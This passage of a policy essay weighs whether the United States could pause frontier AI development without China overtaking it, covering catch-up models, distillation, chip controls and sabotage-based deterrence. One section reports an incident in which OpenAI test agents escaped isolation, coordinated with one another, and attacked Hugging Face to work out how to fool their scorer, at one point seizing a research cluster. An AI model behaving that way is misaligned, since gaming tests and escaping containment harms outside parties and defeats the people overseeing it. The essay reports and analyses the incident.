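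Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the dangers of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles, as a follower would. By 1961 it had learned that it was actually in the lead, with 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's four.

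The example only partly fits the theory. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after learning that it was ahead. All four historical cases were chosen to illustrate the model, one for each combination of a large or small gap and open or secret capabilities, so they cannot test it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider what happens if the losing state's tests can cause a disaster. Both states then take less care, because each receives only part of the benefit of its own caution. Roussel and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the race ends with the first superintelligence, but they acknowledge that a loser might carry on. In that case, a follower's reckless attempt to catch up could still harm a leader that won carefully.

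Secrecy does a different kind of harm when rivals can respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh found that a firm whose progress becomes visible only after a delay can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. If the danger is high enough, joint pacing survives any delay. At moderate levels of danger it survives only a short delay, and at low levels the firms race even when the delay is short.

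*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, makes stopping first look safer, provided that the rival notices. Once the danger is high enough, a firm whose rival has stopped prefers to stop too, and it does so if it detects the halt immediately. If detection is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Faster detection does not always help, because it also reduces what each firm loses by waiting for the other to stop first. The model assumes that a firm that stops can never start again. But a state can resume training, so its rival still has to guess how long a halt will last.

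## How long a leader could stop before a rival caught up

Critics of a moratorium assume that China would catch up with the United States before a halt ended. Whether they are right depends on how far behind China is and how quickly Chinese developers would advance while American developers paused.

### How far behind China is

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes two meanings of a gap measured in months. The *backward-looking gap* is how long ago the leader had the follower's current capability, and the *forward-looking gap* is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current capability. Published estimates are usually of the backward-looking gap, because it can be calculated from past test results alone. A government planning a halt needs the forward-looking gap, which has to be forecast.

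Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index of capability, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, and by as little as four months and as much as 14. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months. In June 2026 David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the United States was six to nine months ahead, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

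Other measures make the gap look smaller. According to War on the Rocks, the American lead on the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes, shrank from 17 per cent in 2023 to 2.7 per cent. But a difference in score cannot be converted into months, and people comparing everyday answers may not notice a difference that matters in hacking or research.

Epoch dates each model by its public release, which probably understates the American lead. In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, noted that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. Its writer therefore adds two months to the gap, which would bring the average to about nine months. This adjustment is a personal estimate that outsiders have no good way to check.

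### What China gains by following

Chinese developers stay this close with far less computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much as their Chinese rivals, including what the rivals rent abroad. Based on how capability has risen with computing power, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute thinks Chinese laboratories recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, according to ChinaTalk.

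Distillation is a common technique that developers use legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models (CNAS, 2026), but American companies object when competitors use it on theirs. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) cited Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. In September Anthropic reported another 151 million exchanges by Alibaba. Both counts are Anthropic's own, and Anthropic wants Congress to outlaw this use of distillation.

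ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", from cycling, where a rider behind the leader faces less wind resistance. A laboratory a few months behind can adopt proven methods, buy training data for a fraction of what the first customer paid, read published research and perhaps benefit from espionage. ChinaTalk suspects that following is worth somewhat more than the institute's figure of 6.5 months, but acknowledges that the evidence for that figure is scarce.

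American companies now hide their models' full reasoning, which was the main source of data for distillers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data available to distillers by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects them to find ways around the defence. Customers can still see the steps a model takes when it writes and tests software, so a competitor can learn from those steps.

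### Why a follower slows as it catches up

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows why a follower that depends on the leader would take longer to catch up than its lag suggests. In this model, the follower advances each month by a fixed amount, *a*, through its own research, and by a fixed share, *d*, of the remaining gap through diffusion, meaning everything it learns from the leader. With a gap of *G*, it gains *a* + *dG* a month. As the follower gets closer, it has less left to copy, so it slows down.

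Suppose the leader gains 10 points of capability a month and is 60 points ahead, a lead of six months. The follower keeps pace by gaining 2 points a month from its own research and 8 from diffusion, so *d* is 8/60, or about 13 per cent of the gap per month. If the leader then halts, the follower still gains 10 points a month at first. Six months later it is 19 points behind and gaining only 4.5 a month. It catches up 12 months after the halt.

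The general result comes from adding up the time each part of the gap takes to close. When the remaining gap is *g*, a small slice of it takes the size of the slice divided by *a* + *dg*. Adding the slices from 0 to *G* gives the catch-up time:

*T* = ln(1 + *dG*/*a*)/*d*,

where ln is the natural logarithm. In the example, *dG*/*a* is 4, and ln 5 divided by 0.133 is about 12 months. If the follower's own research supplied half of its progress, it would catch up in 8.3 months. If it supplied everything, the follower would need six months, the same as its lag.

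The formula also shows how much worse a long halt is than a short one. This table assumes the same 60-point lead and gives the leader's position at the end of its halt, measured in months of its normal progress.

| Follower's progress from its own research | Six-month halt | One-year halt | Two-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.9 months ahead | level | 2.4 months behind |
| 50% | 1.3 months ahead | 1.8 months behind | 7.8 months behind |
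| 100% | level | 6 months behind | 18 months behind |

The bottom row matches the earlier example, in which country A halted for a year and ended six months behind. If country B had relied heavily on copying, it would have gained much less. The table holds the pace of the follower's own research constant, but growing computing power and better AI assistants would speed it up, so the two-year figures are probably too favorable to the leader.

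Some Chinese executives agree that copying has limits. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told the company's AI division to stop distilling other companies' models. According to one Chinese outlet's paraphrase, his reason was that copying Claude would let ByteDance keep closing the gap, but that Claude would be "difficult to truly surpass". The Information reported instead that ByteDance wanted to avoid angering the White House. Both accounts appear in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*.

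### Where the twelve months come from

The twelve-month figure is an assumption. Gan took it, along with a lead of four to eight months, from a scenario in *How to pace the US frontier* by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then calculated how much diffusion would make the follower take that long. In a version of the model where research speeds up over time, diffusion would have to account for 81 per cent of the follower's progress at the start. That percentage is not evidence for the twelve months, because it was derived from them.

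Estimates of computing power offer a partial check. The twelve months fit only if the follower's own research runs at just 13 per cent of the leader's speed when both have equally good models. Gan assumes that quadrupling computing power doubles research speed, so a country would reach 13 per cent with 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power. China has more than that, and if the United States has 16 times as much as China, as the Institute for Progress estimates, the same rule puts Chinese research at a quarter of American speed.

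Gan also calculates that a stronger follower with the same six-month lag would catch up in 9.1 months if its own research ran at 27 per cent of the leader's speed, and in 7.6 months at 42 per cent. The institute's ratio makes nine months a better guess than twelve. A longer true lag, which ChinaTalk's point about unreleased models would imply, would raise the figure.

The institute's other estimate gives an upper limit on how long the lead would last during a halt. If Chinese laboratories would be 13 months behind without distillation, they should reach today's American level in about 13 months even if they copied nothing more, as long as their computing power kept growing at its usual rate. American models already on sale would help them get there sooner. A six-month halt therefore looks fairly safe on most of these numbers, but a one-year halt could easily end the American lead.

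### Slowing down without being overtaken

A leader that keeps moving, even slowly, is in a much stronger position than one that stops. If it gains *v* points a month, the gap settles at (*v* − *a*)/*d*, the size at which the follower progresses as fast as the leader. As long as *v* is at least *a*, the follower never passes, because once it drew level it would have nothing left to copy and could rely only on its own research.

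With the numbers from the first example, the leader's normal speed is 10 points a month and the follower's own research adds 2.

| Leader's speed, points a month | What happens to the 60-point lead | Catch-up time if the leader halts later |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | stays at 60 | 12 months |
| 6 | shrinks towards 30 | 8 months |
| 4 | shrinks towards 15 | 5 months |
| 2 | shrinks towards 0 but never closes | almost none |
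| 1 | the follower passes after 16 months | none |
| 0 | the follower passes after 12 months | none |

A leader that slowed to 40 per cent of normal speed would stay ahead indefinitely. But it could later stop for less than half as long before a rival caught up, so it could not plan to slow down now and still stop for a year if something went wrong.

In Gan's full model, a leader that puts half its computing power into making models more capable could cut that share to 0.86 per cent and still stay ahead. The figure is this low because the model assumes a very weak follower. If two countries have equally good models and neither can copy from the other, the one that puts more computing power into research advances faster. If China used half its computing power for research, a country with 16 times as much computing power would have to use about 3 per cent of its own to keep up, and one with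 nine times as much would need nearly 6 per cent, both still far below full speed.

### What a lone halt does to the danger

A rival catching up matters less if the halt makes a disaster much less likely. Gan estimates the chance of disaster over a period that starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The period lasts 18 months at full speed, and Gan adopts the AI Futures Project's judgement that one country racing through it has a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, including loss of control. The table shows the chance for the world when a follower is racing too.

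| What the leader does | If the first country to finish ends the danger | If both programmes run to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Races | 80% | 99% |
| Halts for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Halts for 12 months and serves customers instead | 71% | 96% |
| Spends 5% of computing power on capability and 25% on safety throughout | 41% | 86% |
| Slows down whenever the monthly risk reaches a cap | 97% | 99% |

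A lone halt cuts the risk from 80 to 29 per cent, mainly because the leader moves its computing power into safety research, and what it learns makes every later model safer. A joint halt of the same length cuts the risk only slightly further, to 27 per cent. Its advantage is that it can last longer, and after two years the risk falls to 7 per cent.

The first column depends on a large assumption, that whichever country finishes first can end the danger from the other's programme. Gan suggests it might do this through some defensive intervention. If it can't, the follower's less careful programme continues and the leader's halt barely changes the outcome. Anyone who thinks a lone American halt would make the world much safer therefore has to explain how the United States would afterwards stop or secure China's AI.

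Pacing can also backfire, as it does under the monthly cap. The cap slows the leader most near the end of the period, when models are most dangerous, and this gives the follower time to build equally powerful systems with half as much safety knowledge. The leader can avoid this by slowing down early.

These percentages depend on the scenario. When Gan doubles the length of the full-speed period to 36 months, the risk is 87 per cent with racing and 49 per cent with the best-timed lone halt. If one country's full-speed risk were 25 per cent instead of 75, a race would carry a risk of 28 per cent, so there would be much less risk for a halt to prevent.

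### Pacing with a large computing advantage

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that the United States can slow AI research and development and keep its lead over China because its main advantage is computing power. In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power as China. He describes this as a multi-year lead, compared with a US lead of a few months in research. Under the proposal, American companies would keep deploying AI but limit the computing power they use to build better models.

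A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart. Research does not speed up in proportion to computing power, so the American laboratory may be only about 1.9 times as fast when the two have equally good models. It could match its rival's speed with less than a third of its computing power and use the rest for safety and security. Alternatively, it could use twice as much computing power for research as its rival and still have plenty left.

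Computing power also determines how much AI a country can use. Even if China's AI were as good as that of the United States, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers, including several defenders for every Chinese attacker. The ratio would be higher if both countries did the same amount of research. Suppose China had 1 unit of computing power, the United States had 9, and each used half a unit for research. China would have 0.5 units left for everything else, and the United States would have 8.5, or 17 times as much.

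Parrack adds that racing is slower than it looks. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, so a steadier pace might lose little time. It would also give companies time to protect their models from theft.

The case is strongest for a modest slowdown that leaves the two countries with similar models. Having more defenders helps less if China's models become better and find flaws that all nine defenders miss. The United States also has less room to slow down when individual laboratories are compared instead of countries. On Gan's figures, a Chinese laboratory that did research at 1/1.9, or 53 per cent, of American speed would catch up with a leader that stopped in about seven months.

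Other counts of computing power differ in date and in what they include, but all put the United States well ahead of China. In May 2025 RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* gave the United States 77 per cent of capacity and China 12, a ratio of about six to one. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* assumed five to one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* started from ten to one, and estimated that the safety rules campaigners actually propose would affect the race by only 1 or 2 per cent.

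### Limiting research or delaying releases

ChinaTalk compares two ways the United States could slow down alone. One is to limit what goes into research, for example by capping computing power or the use of AI to automate the work. The other is to delay releasing new models so they can be tested for longer.

Limits on research would cost the United States part of its lead, but ChinaTalk thinks they probably would not lose it. Each further step in capability takes several times more computing power, so giving up half of it sets a laboratory back less than one might expect. On the Institute for Progress figures, a 16-fold advantage is four doublings and produces 13 months, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. What would be left after a cut depends on how distillation works:

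| American computing power | Lead from computing power | If distillation recovers 6.5 months | If it recovers half the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Cut by half | 9.8 months | 3.3 months | 4.9 months |
| Cut by three quarters | 6.5 months | none | 3.3 months |

The last column seems more accurate for large cuts, because a shorter lead leaves a rival less to copy. A cut of three quarters would still halve the lead.

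ChinaTalk concludes that delaying releases, by contrast, would probably leave the true gap unchanged and might widen it. If following American models saves Chinese laboratories six months, and American companies hold back each new model for an extra six months, the Chinese laboratories lose about six months of new material. American companies would lose revenue, but their Chinese competitors would not necessarily gain it.

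Delaying a model's release does nothing about the danger it poses inside the laboratory, and the delay could look like a defeat. Epoch's seven-month gap is measured by release dates, so if American laboratories delayed their releases by about six months, the gap would shrink to about one month even though they were as far ahead as before.

Nobody has agreed how large a lead the United States would need before it could slow down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington this question, and none had a clear answer. Their implicit answer seemed to be "the larger, the better", and a government that thinks this way will never consider its lead large enough to slow down.

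### Theft and a national effort

The estimates so far assume that the follower learns gradually. A follower that stole the leader's best model would close the gap immediately. In Gan's formula, both *G* and the catch-up time would drop to zero. Parrack warns that American laboratories are not on course to secure their models against a state, and calls the lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal them. A halt would leave the most valuable model unchanged for months, so the laboratory would have to guard it well, but the halt would also free engineers for that work.

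China could also concentrate its chips in a single national project. Both countries currently spread their chips among many developers. A project with three or four times the computing power of today's leading Chinese laboratory would match a leading American one. An American halt might give Beijing a reason to try, because catching up would be feasible.

Other Chinese strengths would probably matter less during a short halt. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but AI developers have little use for the extra power without advanced chips. Some prominent researchers have moved back to China from America, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025, according to Qian.

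### How chip controls affect the time available

The United States has been trying to limit China's access to chips since 2022. The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026) reports that when the US tightened its rules in 2023, many Chinese companies began renting computing power in other countries, particularly in Southeast Asia. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more computing power than a small cluster of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

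The rule could have a large effect. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented machines supply a fifth of China's AI computing power, and a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that the Institute for Progress puts the rented share at nearly a quarter and attributes another fifth to smuggled chips.

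How much time the rule gains depends largely on enforcement. ChinaTalk calculates that each 10 percentage points of rented computing power the rule stops would put China's supply for frontier training a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028. To gain the six months in the article's title, the United States would have to stop about half of the rented supply. The rule exempts machines used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for users, and it does not yet cover Chinese companies that rent inside the United States. Intermediaries have got around earlier controls.

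Chinese companies already expect delays. Tencent's president said training of its Hunyuan models would slow. In *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Lin cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations who said the gap between the company's major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all overseas computing power. The largest companies can draw on stockpiles of Nvidia chips, and smaller ones might be able to rent machines in Japan or Kazakhstan.

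Controls on chips and defences against copying support each other. Chris McGuire argued in a discussion at the Council on Foreign Relations that the United States probably cannot stop distillation, but can deny China the computing power it needs to use what it copies. In Gan's model, cutting the follower's own research by a quarter adds 1.5 months to its catch-up time, and halving diffusion adds 2.9 months. Doing both would help a leader that wanted to stop for a year, but would not make a halt of several years safe.

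Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese laboratories, argues that defending the American lead would make talks with China about safety more likely to succeed. Export controls on chips meant to protect that lead could have the opposite effect, because Beijing suspects the United States of trying to contain China. The controls also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips.

China's AI chip industry is still some way behind its foreign rivals. Huawei's leading AI chip is slightly worse for training than the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, according to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*. The memory maker CXMT has started producing a type of chip that its South Korean competitors began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of the ones it makes are usable. Analysts whom Lin cites expect Huawei's systems to fill part of the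 gap by 2027, and Alibaba says it is already training its next Qwen models on its own chips.

An American halt in the next year or so would therefore come while Chinese developers were unusually short of computing power. A longer halt would give Chinese factories more time to end the shortage, so today's estimates of the gap would be a less reliable guide to who would be ahead when American training resumed.

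## What a state risks by racing

Stopping alone is a mistake only if racing would leave the country better off. In RAND's model, one number, *c*, represents every danger of racing, and both countries bear these dangers equally. But some dangers fall mainly on the country that races, and these grow with the size of the prize it is racing for.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the case for racing for the sake of argument and ask what else follows from it. That case assumes that artificial superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. A state could safely come second if the advantage were not decisive, and its rivals would not be racing if their governments did not understand that it was.

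A decisive advantage would require a way to overcome nuclear deterrence. A project that might provide one threatens the survival of every nuclear-armed rival, so a rival would have good reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before the project finished. The rival might use hacking or conventional missiles and hope the war stayed limited.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a racing state might avoid such an attack:

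- Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then they would not be racing to build it, and nobody would need to beat them.
- It might hide the project. This would be hard, because rivals can observe construction, energy use and supply chains, and even the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
- Its rivals might hold off because they expected to win. That requires a very close race, which leaves no time for caution.

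Better security can prevent rivals from keeping pace by stealing the research, but an attack may then be their only way to stop the project.

It is hard to predict whether a government would attack a nuclear power over a computing project. The paper cites a war game in which players who fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict, but the players, unlike a government, did not risk having their cities destroyed.

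A racing state also risks losing control of its AI. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely this is, but argue that a system powerful enough to give a state a decisive lead would make it worse and more probable. It would be worse because an AI that could defeat any army could also defeat its owner's. It would be more probable because the very fast progress needed for a decisive lead would leave developers little time to replace control methods that had worked only on weaker systems. The claim about severity is more secure, since fast progress would raise the risk less if control turned out to be easy.

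Even a system that stayed under control could endanger the country that built it. The few people who commanded it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. This weakens the argument that America should win the race in order to protect democracy. The risk would exist without a race, so it is also a reason not to build superintelligence at all, but the secrecy and haste of a race would make it worse.

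Katzke and Futerman conclude that states are in a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game. In their illustrative payoffs, read in the order that fits their argument, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it stops alone. On these numbers, a state should hold back if it is at least 11 per cent confident that its rival will too. The threshold is low because joint restraint is worth five times as much as racing alone. If the rival is certain to race, racing is still better, so the paper supports a joint halt more than a lone one.

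### If the lead would be large but not decisive

Katzke and Futerman expect that if AI improves gradually, the gains will spread between countries and rivals will stay roughly level. Countries would then have less reason to race or to attack each other.

A lead could also fall between these cases, bringing years of better hacking and intelligence but no power to disarm a rival. A state might think such a lead worth racing for even if its rival would not go to war to prevent it. Suppose country B would lose 100 units if country A dominated it. Attacking A's data centres would prevent this, but B would lose 30 units on average, counting the chance of a wider war. B should attack only if it thinks A's project has more than a 30 per cent chance of producing domination. If B puts the chance at 10 per cent, it holds back, and A can race for the smaller gains without provoking a strike.

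The danger at home would also shrink, because the army and the courts could still stop people who had only a modest technical advantage. Loss of control would remain a serious risk, because an AI system could cause a disaster without being able to defeat every army. Slower progress would, however, give developers more time to test the system.

The argument in The Manhattan Trap therefore applies mainly to people who think superintelligence would give a state a decisive advantage. The paper says that the dominant view in American politics is to preserve a general technological lead, which need not involve a race to superintelligence. However, B acts on its own estimate of the danger. An American president who says that "whoever wins AI wins" may raise that estimate and bring B closer to attacking, even if he is wrong about the technology.

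### Punishing the state that races

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using rivals' motive to attack as a way to keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The paper describes *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, in which any state that makes a bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. This expectation should deter every state from trying.

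The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War form of nuclear deterrence. Under MAIM, however, states would act before an attack, when a rival's project looked like an imminent threat, particularly if it began an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research and development with no human involvement. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

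Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists forms that sabotage could take, from mildest to most severe: cyberattacks on training runs, cut cables, assassinations of researchers, missile strikes and nuclear weapons. A state could start with the mildest and show that it was prepared to go further.

Under MAIM, a state that races risks sabotage by its rivals, whereas critics of a moratorium say that states are punished for restraint. In the earlier worked example with a shared cost of 1, a state gets 7.2 by racing alone and 7 if both states are cautious. If it expects sabotage to lower its payoff by more than 0.2 on average, it no longer gains by racing against a cautious rival.

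MAIM could also make a lone halt less dangerous. In the same example, a country that is cautious alone gets only 4.8, because it cannot interfere with its rival's project. If it could disable that project, it could stop its own training without accepting defeat, though it would run some risk of war. It would need to maintain its means of sabotage during the halt, because hacking tools built on older models might become less effective, though missiles would not.

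### Whether the threat would work

Delaney divides the prediction that MAIM will restrain the United States into three claims and gives a personal estimate for each:

| Claim | Probability if the claims above it are true |
|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | 70% |
| China will respond with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
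| The United States will back down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these estimates gives about 25 per cent. Raising each estimate by ten points gives 39 per cent, and lowering each by ten gives 15 per cent. On any of these figures, a government that stopped training could not count on MAIM to stop its rival.

One reason for doubt is that a state can only sabotage a project it knows about. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes this point, and MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that the scheme assumes rivals can detect some dangerous level of progress in time to stop it. David Abecassis, one of MAIM's critics, argues that a recursion might take days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years, and that inspections would let states act on earlier warnings. The projections are untested. Delaney adds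 that many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of model will lead to superintelligence, so China might see what American developers were doing and still not recognise the danger.

It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, the use of a nuclear weapon. An AI developer could add chips and automate a little more of its research each month without taking any step that obviously justified sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can deter too. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. But the gradual automation of research is harder to notice than a cyberattack that shuts down the power grid. Amodei believes that AI has already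 begun to speed up its own development, and this has not led anyone to bomb a data centre.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND further object that sabotage may leave a state no worse off than a halt would, since it loses its AI programme either way. Suppose halting is worth 0, a successful bid for dominance is worth 10, and sabotage works nine times in ten and leaves the racer at 0. Racing is then worth 1 on average, so the state should try it. To deter the state, successful sabotage would have to leave it below about −1.1 instead of at 0. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the racer would also have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and that by refusing to negotiate it would reveal its intentions and justify harsher measures.

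Harsher measures could start a war, and a government with poor intelligence might attack a project that posed no threat. Hendrycks and Khoja say these dangers come from the race to superintelligence itself, and that agreed warnings and gradual steps would reduce them. This is a reasonable argument for preferring MAIM to an unregulated race, but in making it they also concede that racing brings a risk of war whether or not anyone adopts MAIM.

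Finally, a state could make its AI programme hard to sabotage by moving it underground or spreading training across many sites. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects could resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missiles and would become dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja think that frontier data centres are too big and give off too much heat to bury easily, and that a state would fall behind while trying to protect them.

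MAIM's supporters want projects to remain vulnerable to sabotage, so Delaney notes that they might advise against the highest level of cybersecurity. But a leader that wants to slow down needs that level of security to protect its lead from theft. Some measures would protect against theft more than sabotage, but keeping foreign spies out of a laboratory also makes it harder for rivals to see that it is not preparing a bid for dominance.

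### The attack on Hugging Face

The best recent evidence about how well developers control their AI comes from an accident at OpenAI. In July 2026 the company was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. It meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them set up a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

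The agents were trying to pass their test. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer. They believed the scorer would check how they had found each answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They were wrong about the check, so the attack did not raise their scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from a group of 198 that none of the company's models had solved.

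OpenAI was slow to notice what its agents were doing. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the managers who handled a security problem in early July did not understand the significance of this. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. By then, some agents had gained full control of one of the company's research clusters. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

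OpenAI was able to stop the agents, so this was not a full loss of control. Investigators did not find that the agents were trying to do harm. A Hugging Face employee who helped write its report told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". Some of OpenAI's agents identified the attack as wrong and refused to join.

OpenAI had also run the tests without many of the safeguards it uses in its products. In later trials, the standard ChatGPT setup made agents more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure, and the company says its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. These are OpenAI's own findings, and Wijk and colleagues did not check them. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as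 agents improve.

The incident is strong evidence that a leading developer can lose track of its agents for more than a week. It is much weaker evidence about the chance of a catastrophe, which depends on what more capable systems would try to do and whether anyone could stop them. The Decoder reported that METR, the research group that employs two of the three investigators, wants future inquiries to examine whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. Ajeya Cotra, one of the two, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last.

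An accident like this could be especially dangerous between states threatening to sabotage each other's AI. If the agents had broken into a Chinese company, the Chinese government would have had to decide whether the break-in was an accident or an American attack, and OpenAI itself did not know for nine days.

### The less careful rival

People who accept all these dangers can still prefer to race, because Americans would also suffer if China lost control of a powerful AI system, and an American halt might leave the most dangerous work to less careful developers. OpenAI gives this worry some support by predicting that many other companies' models, including open-source ones, will soon be as capable as those in the July incident.

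Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a government might reason. The United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it expects a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, and that China will then either lose control or dominate the United States. The American government regards loss of control and Chinese domination as equally bad, so it builds because it thinks that is less likely to end in disaster.

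The example leaves out the risk that racing will start a war. If racing also carried a separate 11 per cent chance of a ruinous war, the total risk would be about 20 per cent whether the United States raced or stopped alone. With any greater chance of war, the United States would do better to stop even if China did not.

The comparison also changes if loss of control is the only concern. The risk after an American halt is then the chance that China builds superintelligence multiplied by the chance that it loses control of it:

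| Chance that China builds it | China loses control 10% of the time | 20% of the time | 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 4% | 10% |
| 50% | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| 100% | 10% | 20% | 50% |

An American programme with a 10 per cent risk is safer than a halt only where the table shows a risk above 10 per cent. If China is certain to build superintelligence, racing is safer even if China is only slightly less careful than the United States. If China has a 20 per cent chance of building it, racing is safer only if China would lose control more than half the time. With these figures, the case for racing depends mostly on the fear of Chinese domination. A halt could also lower China's chance of success, because its developers would have fewer new American models to learn from.

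There is little evidence on whether the United States or China would be more careful. The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026) notes that China introduced its first major AI regulations in 2021 and that Xi Jinping called for strong oversight in a speech in 2026, while President Trump has resisted regulation. Neither laws nor speeches show how well a laboratory controls its models. But an American company lost track of its agents in July, so Americans cannot assume that their own developers are more careful.

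Even if China is less careful, the benefit of winning depends on whether the winner can end the danger from the other programme, as in Gan's estimates. Suppose China is certain to build superintelligence, with a 20 per cent risk of losing control. If the United States builds it first with a 10 per cent risk and cannot stop China, the combined risk is 28 per cent, compared with 20 per cent if the United States did not build it. To make the world safer by racing, the United States would need enough power over China to shut down its most important technology project. China would have reason to attack before the United States gained that power.

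## Why a promise to stop is hard to believe

The United States and China might both prefer a joint halt to a dangerous race, but they could still fail to get one, because each would have to stop while suspecting that the other would cheat. On 8 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). No agreement to pause existed at the time, so Bessent was ruling out a pause based on a prediction about China rather than a violation.

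Suspicion can also end a pause that has already begun. A government that expects the pause to collapse will keep its chips ready and its training teams together, so that it doesn't start the next race behind. Its rival may take these preparations for a plan to cheat and start preparing too. In the earlier assurance game, each side needed to be at least 60 per cent confident of the other's restraint to hold back itself. If the preparations lower that confidence from 65 to 55 per cent, both sides race, although neither wanted to.

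### The commitment problem

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why states fight wars when a settlement would leave both sides better off. He sets aside leaders who are irrational or who profit personally from war, and finds two main reasons why sensible governments might still fail to agree. Either reason could also prevent a joint halt to AI training, as could misperception, but the remedies differ.

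| Obstacle | Example in a joint halt | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Misperception | American officials wrongly believe that China wants to race | Better analysis and more contact |
| Private information | China knows how advanced its best model is and gains by hiding it | Evidence that would be hard to fake |
| Commitment problem | Both sides know the facts and want the halt, but one would later gain by breaking it | Changing what it would gain |

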